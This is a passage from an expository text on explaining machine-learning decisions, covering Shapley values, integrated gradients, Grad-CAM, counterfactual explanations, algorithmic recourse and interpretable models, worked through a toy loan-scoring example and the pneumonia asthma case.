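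Ben's score can be compared with that of a *reference input*, here an applicant with insufficient income, high debt and a blemished history, who scores 20. Replacing the reference applicant's income with Ben's adds 30 points, and then replacing the history with Ben's clean one adds 20. In the reverse order, history adds nothing and income adds 50. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 40 points and history 10. Debt contributes 0 because Ben's debt is as high as the reference applicant's. The contributions add up to 50, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

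The general formula for input *i* among *n* inputs is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs. The function *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input *i* also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

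Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole difference.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two parts, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two parts.

Ben's case shows why the axioms allow only one answer. By additivity, his 50 points can be split into 30*I* and 20(*I*×*H*), and each part can be divided between the inputs separately. Only income affects the first part, so it gets all 30 points by the dummy axiom. In the second part, neither input adds anything without the other, so each gets 10 points by symmetry and efficiency.

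*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized this rule as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It showed that six earlier methods, including LIME, explain a prediction in the same form, as a base value plus one number per input. Within that form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. *Local accuracy* means that the base value and the inputs' numbers add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that absent inputs get zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall. LIME's hand-chosen weights can break local accuracy, as they did in the surrogate that gave Ben 65.

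These theorems make the Shapley division consistent, but not informative for every purpose. A reader who sees "income 40, history 10" can't tell that the history would have added nothing without the income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review an extension called the Shapley–Taylor index, which can report pairs of inputs separately. For Ben it would give 30 to income alone, nothing to history alone and 20 to the pair. This describes the formula better, but a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs to report.

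### Compared with whom?

Ana's Shapley values depend heavily on the applicant she is compared with. The last row of the table compares her with *background data*, here all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an input's Shapley value against background data is the average of its values against each background case.

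| Reference for Ana (score 60) | Reference score | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the three advantages | 20 | +30 | +10 | 0 |
| Applicant with all three advantages | 80 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 45 | +17.5 | +5 | −7.5 |

Every row is correct. The first explains why Ana did better than the weakest possible applicant, which she never asked. The second identifies the flaw in her application that led to the refusal. The reference is what Miller's account of everyday explanation calls the foil, the alternative against which an outcome is explained. Software that sets the reference by default therefore determines which question Ana's explanation answers.

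Converting attributions to percentages increases the danger. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI in financial regulation, reproduces a sample sentence for insurance customers that attributes a premium to driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The sentence gives neither the direction of each effect nor what the customer is being compared with. A similar letter based on the first row would attribute Ana's refusal 75% to her income and 25% to her debt, although both counted in her favour.

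Comparing an applicant with a background average avoids having to pick one applicant as the reference, which is partly why *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends it. But the average applicant in the table scores 45 and would also be refused, so a comparison with approved applicants makes more sense for someone who wants to know why she was turned down.

### The cost of an exact answer

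Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every group of inputs. Three inputs form eight groups, and each further input doubles the number. If background data is used to fill in the inputs left out of a group, the model must run many times for each group. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs.

One way out is to sample random orderings and average the results. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum to sampled groups, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's closeness weights with

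(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

where *s* is the size of the group and C(*n*, *s*) is the number of groups of that size. If the regression covered every group, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. The weights favour groups that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With 15 inputs, a group of one counts 1,716 times as much as a group of seven. LIME, by contrast, favours only the nearly complete ones, since those are closest to the original.

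Some models have a structure that makes sampling unnecessary. Many lenders' models are ensembles of decision trees, and Lundberg and colleagues later developed TreeSHAP for these. According to Sarpong and Commey, the computation it requires is proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that product is 400,000, regardless of how many inputs the data has.

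### Inputs that move together

To calculate *v*(*S*), software has to fill in values for the inputs outside the group. The two standard ways to do this with background data give different results whenever inputs depend on each other. The *marginal* version draws the missing values from the background data regardless of the known ones, while the *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match the known values.

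Suppose the lender also records whether applicants own a car, but the formula doesn't use it. Half the applicants have sufficient income, and those are exactly the ones who own cars. The term 30*I* then puts Ana 15 points above the average. The marginal version assigns all 15 points to income. The conditional version assigns 7.5 to income and 7.5 to the car, because knowing that Ana owns a car is enough to know that her income is sufficient.

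*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that crediting an unused input is a mistake, because removing an input is an intervention on the model, which makes the relationships between inputs in the population irrelevant. The paper advises researchers against trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates. SHAP had been ambiguous on this point, since Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional expectations but then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which yields the marginal version.

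The marginal version is also flawed because it runs the model on applicants with sufficient income and no car, who don't exist in this population. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where many of the artificial cases lie well outside the training data. The model's outputs for such cases are extrapolations and may have little to do with how it treats real people. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers built a model that discriminated against real people but not in artificial cases, so the explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP showed no discrimination.

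In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, which therefore received a marginal value of zero. It still received a nonzero conditional value because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They then ran one test on loans and one on genes.

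For the loan test, Chen and colleagues trained a model of default risk on data from the lending site LendingClub. They let each hypothetical applicant reset up to ten inputs to the average, starting with those the attribution ranked highest. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than the conditional ranking did. This result was close to guaranteed, as they more or less acknowledge, because in a linear model the marginal value is the effect of resetting an input to its average. The test does confirm that conditional values can lead an applicant to change an input the model never uses.

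In the gene test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did. The model was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, so it helped that conditional values spread credit across the group. Marginal values gave a similar benefit when used with a different model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, so a scientist looking for the relevant genes may do better to change the model than the explanation method.

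For a credit decision, the marginal version fits best because Ana is asking about the lender's formula. A regulator has more reason to look at both versions, because conditional values can show that a model's scores track an attribute the lender excluded, such as ethnicity. However, these values cannot show whether the model exploits stand-ins for ethnicity or uses legitimate inputs that happen to correlate with it.

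Conditional values are also much harder to compute, since each group of inputs needs its own estimate of how the rest are distributed. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares ways to make these estimates. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses *tabular foundation models*, networks that have already learned from many tables and can make predictions about a new one without further training. This removes the need to train a separate model for each group. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead starts from the version that ignores unused inputs and restricts it to realistic cases.

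### Following the slope of a network

Neural networks that process images have far too many inputs for most of these methods, but their developers can compute the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, which an outsider limited to queries cannot run, gives the gradient for every pixel. Early saliency maps displayed these numbers directly, or multiplied by the pixel values.

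A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input, so it can miss the most important inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

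Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along the whole straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the reference to the real case. For Ben, the reference is again the applicant with nothing, and income and history rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for income is 30 + 20*H*, which rises from 30 to 50 and averages 40. The gradient for history is 20*I*, which rises from 0 to 20 and averages 10. These averages equal the Shapley values. Multiplying the final gradients by Ben's inputs would give 50 and 20, which counts the joint bonus twice.

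Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can give different results. For example, a model's output might be the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one throughout. The Shapley rule gives each input half because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference between the two methods is "somewhat subjective".

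A sum over 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximates the integral to within 5%, and the user can check it by confirming that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. Shapley values take much more computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering already needs 10,000 runs of the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in networks. In one that classified questions by the type of answer they required, they found that the name "Charles" was a cue for yes-or-no questions. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

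Like Shapley values, integrated gradients needs a reference, and the original suggestion for images was a black one. The first factor in the formula is then zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel can never receive credit, even if the network recognises a penguin by its black back. Sarpong and Commey consider the black reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. The path from the reference to the input also passes through unnatural inputs, a problem for which Sundararajan and colleagues criticised Shapley values. A half-faded photograph is unlike the training data, and no applicant has half of "sufficient income". Later variants bend the path around unhelpful regions, replace fading with blurring, or average over many references.

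Sundararajan and colleagues argued that natural axioms single out integrated gradients among methods of its kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims. The paper gives four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely within a defined class.

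*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, answers the simpler question of which region of an image counted towards a label. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce *feature maps*, grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last such layer, where the patterns are closest to recognisable parts of objects. For a label such as "cat", it first gives each map *Aₖ* a weight, the average gradient of the cat score over the map's *Z* cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

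*wₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)

heat map = max(0, Σ *wₖAₖ*)

The last step removes regions that lower the score for "cat", such as a dog in the same photo. The resulting map is coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show that the cat's head mattered but not which whiskers did. The map also does not divide the score among its cells, so nobody can check that their values add up to the score.

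Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated the maps partly by comparing a box drawn around the highlighted region with the object's true position. Their top guess failed 56.5% of the time, against 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. These scores are weak evidence about what the network used because, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe, a network may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. An accurate explanation would then highlight the leaf and score worse. Averaging the gradients over a whole feature map can also misplace the highlights. A later variant, HiResCAM, fixes this by multiplying gradients and feature maps cell by cell before adding up the results.

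### Stating the choices

Every attribution method requires such choices. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three common ways to fill in missing inputs (at random, conditionally or according to a causal model) and treats the usual options as suboptimal. Sarpong and Commey conclude from a review of 105 works that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions. Two methods often disagree about a case, and this may be because they measure different things.

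As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist of what to report when publishing attributions. It includes the reference or background data, the treatment of missing inputs, the number of samples, the random seeds, tests of the explanation and its known weaknesses. The first item is which output the attribution explains. This matters here because the lender produces both a score and a decision, but it is easy to skip because it seems obvious. If the attribution explains the decision, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, Ben's income and history each get half the credit, instead of the 40 and 10 points they get for the score, because he needed both to get the loan. Debt gets zero for everyone. Compared with the applicant with no advantages, Ana's attributions are all zero, since the lender would have refused them both.

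## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

Suppose the lender writes to Ana that it would have approved her if she had a clean payment history. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a *counterfactual explanation*. It states that the model returned its result because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned a different one if those inputs alone had been different. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Applicants can use such an explanation without knowing the model's internals, and companies need not disclose them. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that information of this kind might satisfy data protection law.

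### Searching for the nearest approval

Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal. The lender would also have approved Ana with a clean history and high debt, which scores 70. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the input closest to the real one that gets the desired result. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the parameters. To find a counterfactual, software holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input *x*′ to minimise

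λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the model, *y*′ is the desired score and *d* is the distance from the real input *x*. The number λ sets how much it matters to miss the target, and the software raises it until the score is close enough.

Taken literally, this formula would produce strange advice for Ana. Suppose *d* counts the facts that change and the target is 70. If she only clears her history, one fact changes but her score overshoots the target by ten points, for a total of 100λ + 1. If she also takes on high debt, two facts change and her score hits the target exactly, for a total of 2. When λ is large, the second total is lower, so the software would recommend that she clear her history and take on more debt.

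*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a version that avoids this problem by requiring only that the decision change, and then minimising the distance. The answer for Ana is to change *H* from 0 to 1, which raises her score to 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 = 80. Changing only her income or only her debt would lower her score to 30 or 50.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score, then looked for the input changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, race (coded as 0 or 1) took values like 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4.

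Squared distance treats one grade point like one test point, although grades vary much less. It also prefers many small changes to one large one. The replacement was

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on input *k*. Two changes of one unit now cost the same as one change of two units, whereas squaring would charge 2 for the first and 4 for the second. With this distance, none of the five printed counterfactuals altered earlier grades. For both Black students among the five, however, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race alone would not have shown the opposite, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on.

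A nearby input can also be impossible. In image recognition, changes too small for people to see can flip a network's label, and the altered picture is unlike any real photograph. Search methods guard against this with *plausibility* constraints, such as requiring inputs to stay within the range of the training data or in regions where real cases are common. Gradient-based search suits neural networks, while integer programming works better for yes-or-no and whole-number inputs. Genetic algorithms need only the model's outputs. Wachter and colleagues generate varied counterfactuals by starting the search from several random points and keeping the different answers.

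### Why Ana's two explanations disagree

Payment history got no credit in Ana's Shapley values when she was compared with the applicant who had no advantages, yet it is the only thing her counterfactual changes. Both explanations are correct, because the Shapley values explain her lead over that weaker applicant, while the counterfactual shows what would have got her approved.

Attribution and counterfactuals can disagree even when both consider the same direction of change, because attribution divides up a score while a counterfactual identifies changes that would cross the threshold. An applicant with none of the advantages scores 60 points less than one with all three, and 10 of those points come from debt. The nearest counterfactual for that applicant is sufficient income and a clean history, without any change in debt, because debt never changes an outcome.

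### Changes a person can make

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit applicant who would have been approved at the age of 50 or younger. This explanation might help the applicant argue that the model discriminates by age, but it is useless as advice. The applicant might be able to act on an explanation that involved cancelling some credit cards.

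Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering *actionable* inputs. They look for the cheapest action *a* that solves

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *A*(*x*) contains the changes open to this person. It allows no change to an applicant's age, lets a PhD go from "no" to "yes" but not back, and keeps the number of credit cards whole. For models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, an integer-programming solver either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second. Most other explanation methods cannot provide such a proof, since a search that finds nothing may simply have missed something.

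Whether Ana has recourse depends on how the lender defines a clean history. If a late payment stops counting after three years, she can wait. If "clean" means never having paid late, she can never score more than 60, so she has no recourse even though her counterfactual is still true.

Ustun and colleagues found almost exactly this problem in models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Some people had no recourse because one input recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted, and the researchers suggested recording *recent* defaults instead. The models differed in a setting that discourages the use of many inputs. It had little effect on accuracy, but at its strictest it meant that the median person with recourse had to move at least one input by 39 percentiles instead of 20.

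In a second experiment, the researchers left people under 35 out of the training data, as can happen when young adults have too little credit history to get loans. The median change young adults needed to reverse a decision was 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. These figures assume that a one-percentile move is equally hard for every input, so they are better for comparing models than for judging how much effort a person would need.

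### Actions have side effects

Counterfactuals usually change some inputs and hold the rest fixed, but real actions seldom leave the other inputs unchanged. Karimi and colleagues describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. Together these add $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, which is exactly enough.

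To find such actions, the method needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each input depends on others. The method first works out what is particular to the applicant, here $2,500 of savings beyond the usual 30%. It then applies the action and recalculates everything the action affects.

An action's side effects can also cancel its intended effect. A farming team might move its rice paddy uphill to follow a counterfactual with a higher altitude, but the lower temperature there could leave the predicted yield unchanged.

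On a German credit dataset, the ordinary method recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years. The causal method recommended that he apply the following year for a loan $800 smaller, which would also shorten his repayment period. Across 50 rejected people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. But the researchers calculated effort using causal equations they had fitted themselves, and nobody tested the equations by following the advice.

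Lenders rarely know the true causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore treats it as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use causal models, partly because such models are hard to build and explain. They also point out that people use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If a clerk typed Ana's payment record wrongly, correcting it would not change her income or debt, so it is right to assume that the other inputs stay fixed. That assumption becomes a problem when the counterfactual is used as advice.

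### The provider's choice

If several counterfactuals fit a decision, the lender can choose which to put in its letter. Suppose the lender lowered its threshold to 60. An applicant with sufficient income, high debt and a blemished history scores 50, and could qualify either by reducing debt, which would raise the score to 60, or with a clean history, which would raise it to 70. A lender that also sells debt consolidation might prefer to mention the debt. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) warn in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that model owners could use recommendations to steer applicants towards the institution's goals and away from the applicants' own.

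The usual reply is to provide several counterfactuals. Ustun and colleagues generate a *flipset*, a list of actions that would each reverse the decision. Their software finds the easiest action, rules out that combination of inputs and searches again. They argue that if 15 of the 16 ways to reverse a decision are legally contestable, the model may be too.

Listing every set of changes that would have altered a decision has drawbacks. If an applicant can change ten inputs, there are 1,023 possible combinations, and even if only some would alter the decision, someone has to choose which to show first. Companies may also fear that applicants will pool their lists to reconstruct the model. Campaigners in Germany have tried to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing.

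### How long the advice stays valid

If Ana waits three years for her late payment to lapse, the lender may have retrained its model by then. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could keep using the old model for people in her position, or sign a contract promising approval to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

Freezing the model is not always enough. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated applicants whose circumstances drifted, as they might with inflation, while the model stayed fixed. Existing methods failed more often as the trend grew stronger, including causal methods with a built-in safety margin. A method that accounted for time did better, but it needs a forecast of how people's circumstances will develop. A contract would protect Ana if it required three years without a late payment, which is largely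 up to her. It would do less for someone who was told to get a degree because graduates earn more, but then saw graduate salaries fall.

Advice on how to reverse a rejection is less reliable when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) simulated such a competition in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*. The standard advice is to reach the last round's cutoff, but everyone else who was rejected gets the same advice, and new applicants arrive. Only about 40% of those who made the recommended changes and reapplied were accepted.

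Ceccon and colleagues trained a system to predict how the competition would develop and set higher targets. It could reach a success rate of 95%, but fewer applicants managed the harder changes, and fewer still when the advice had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one. The researchers assumed how persistent the simulated applicants were and how likely they were to succeed, so the 40% is not an estimate for any real admissions office. The underlying problem does not depend on those figures, because a college with 100 places cannot admit 300 people it has promised to admit.

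### Gaming and improvement

An action can change a prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. If Ana persuaded her old creditor to delete an accurate record of a late payment, her score would rise to 80, but she would be no more likely to repay. Researchers call this *gaming*, as opposed to *improvement*.

König and colleagues show that advice to game a model can stop working once people follow it. In their example, a company that screens applicants for programming jobs has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It tells rejected applicants to be more active there, and many install tools that generate activity automatically. GitHub activity then becomes a poor predictor of skill, so the retrained model no longer uses it and rejects the people who followed the advice.

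They tested this with a model of college admissions fitted to real grade data. After retraining, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%, and causal recourse of the kind Karimi and colleagues proposed did equally badly. The rate held steady for applicants whose advice was restricted to actions that cause better grades. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving, so the experiment shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

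One response is to stop models from using inputs that people can game, but this may make them less accurate. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) instead proposes letting the model use such inputs and recommending only actions that also improve the real outcome. Anyone who wanted to contest a decision could ask for a separate explanation that is faithful to the model, including its weaknesses. This proposal also serves Ana's interests because, as Ustun and colleagues note, a loan can harm a borrower who is likely to default on it. But it requires knowing what causes repayment, which is harder than predicting repayment. The 2025 paper also constructs a case in which advice to take a genuinely useful degree stops working after the model is retrained, because the people who follow the advice differ in hidden ways from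 earlier graduates.

### Past cases and training data

The lender could also answer Ana by showing her the most similar applicant it approved. That case works as a counterfactual, and its profile is certainly possible because a real person had it. Ben would be a poor choice, since he differs from Ana in debt as well as payment history. Someone still has to define "similar". The lender's model also only adds up points and doesn't compare applicants, so the resemblance may have had nothing to do with the decision.

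*Training-data attribution* asks which past records made the model treat Ana as it did. The direct test is to delete a record, retrain the model and see how her prediction changes, but a million records would require a million retrainings. *Influence functions*, a tool from statistics, estimate the change without retraining:

change in *f*(*x*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of records and *L*(*z*) is the model's error on record *z*. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) measures how that error changes as the parameters change. The matrix *C* describes how sharply the average error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse converts the gradient into the shift in the parameters if the record were removed. Then ∇*f*(*x*) converts that shift into a change in Ana's prediction.

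Suppose a simple model predicts that Ana will repay with a probability of 75%, because 30 of 40 earlier borrowers did. Without one of the ten defaults, the prediction would be 30/39, which is 1.92 percentage points higher. The influence function estimates this increase as 0.75/40, or 1.88 points.

The calculation is much harder for large networks, because *C* has a row for every parameter, so software can only approximate it, and because training rarely stops at the exact minimum the formula assumes. The results are mainly useful to developers, who might discover that a few mislabelled defaults produced the joint term for income and payment history. Ana can't do anything about other people's loans, but she could object if the records behind her refusal were wrong.

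## Models built to be understood without a separate explanation

Attributions and counterfactuals explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to restrict the model before training so that people can follow it directly. Rudin describes interpretable models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what people already know about the subject. A lender might require that a credit score never fall when income rises, or that it use no more than five facts. The right restriction depends on the field, but a few families of models are common.

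### Point scores and short lists of rules

A *scoring system* assigns a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk estimate. Criminologists have built these by hand since at least 1928, and doctors have hundreds of them. The RiskSLIM algorithm learns them from data instead. One of its models, which Rudin reproduces, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

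| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The arithmetic is easy, but finding the best points is hard. RiskSLIM minimises

average prediction error + λ × (number of facts that get points)

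where the points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Rounding the weights of an ordinary model tends to give inaccurate scores, so the algorithm searches the whole numbers directly. With a moderate number of inputs this takes a few minutes.

Decision trees and rule lists can use the same kind of objective, with the share of misclassified cases as the error and the number of endpoints or rules as the size. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older algorithms are *greedy*, meaning they add the condition that looks best at each step and never revise earlier choices. Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

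The toy loan model shows how a greedy method can fail. The lender approves two of the eight kinds of applicant, so refusing everyone gets two of the eight wrong. A single question about income, payment history or debt still leaves two errors, so a greedy method that counts errors would stop before its first question. But a tree that asks about income and then about payment history makes no mistakes, and under the objective it beats refusing everyone whenever λ is below 0.125. Methods such as GOSDT search for the best tree as a whole, using mathematical bounds to rule out many candidates at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes GOSDT in a large comparison.

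CORELS does the same for rule lists. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list for predicting arrest within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

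### Adding up curves

Points and rules treat everyone within an age band alike. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input a curve instead:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *shape function* *fⱼ* gives how much the model adds or subtracts at each value of input *j*. For probabilities, *g* is usually the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that the contributions can be added. Plotting the curve for age shows the contribution of being 70, which is exact because the model computes its output by adding these numbers.

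A plain GAM cannot represent the lender's joint bonus for income and payment history. Its best fit for the eight applicants is the weighted sum that the consumer group found earlier. *GA2Ms* solve this by adding functions of two inputs, *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*), which people can read as heat maps. The toy loan formula already has this form. To train a GA2M, software first builds the best model without pairs, usually from many shallow decision trees that each use one input. It then searches for pairs that explain the remaining errors and keeps as many as improve predictions on held-out data. The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM) is a widely used version.

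### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. They compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of its inputs. On another dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

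The project used logistic regression anyway. A rule-learning program trained on one of the datasets had found the pattern Lipton later cited: asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar unnoticed patterns. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

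Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model had 56 graphs, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, and the asthma graph showed the same reduction in risk. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led them to discover that the data had no patients in that range. Apparently the staff had recorded normal heart rates as zero. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because people retire and change insurance around then, though this can't be confirmed from the model.

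To repair the model, a doctor can set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because the graphs for related inputs such as wheezing could pick up part of the effect. Few asthmatics went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how much asthma should raise the risk, and the doctor has to rely on medical judgment.

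Whether the curve needs repair depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the usual care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

A model can also become too large to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GA2M had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can study that many graphs, so the researchers sorted them by their effect on each patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from having stayed in hospital 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The sorted list is accurate for the terms it shows, but a dangerous curve could go unnoticed among the thousands that no one examines.

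### Readable steps inside a neural network

Sparse models are poorly suited to images because a few pixels are not enough to identify a bird. *Prototype networks* instead imitate how experts point to parts of a picture. During training, a layer of the network selects parts of training photos as typical examples, or prototypes, of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new photo, the network measures how closely some part of it matches each prototype. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Rudin, who helped develop these networks, reports that they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

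The comparison with the prototypes actually determines the answer, but only the last step is readable. An ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities, and the display does not show whether two patches match because of their colour, texture or lighting.

*Concept bottleneck models* explain their predictions in words instead of pictures. A first stage estimates concepts that people have chosen and labelled in the training data, and a second stage makes the prediction from those concepts alone. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "fluid around the lung" and "collapsed lobe". If the first stage reports fluid but a radiologist sees none, the radiologist can correct it and get a new prediction. Mumuni and Mumuni note that the constraints in such designs can reduce accuracy. If the chosen concepts leave out something important, the second stage has no proper way to use it.

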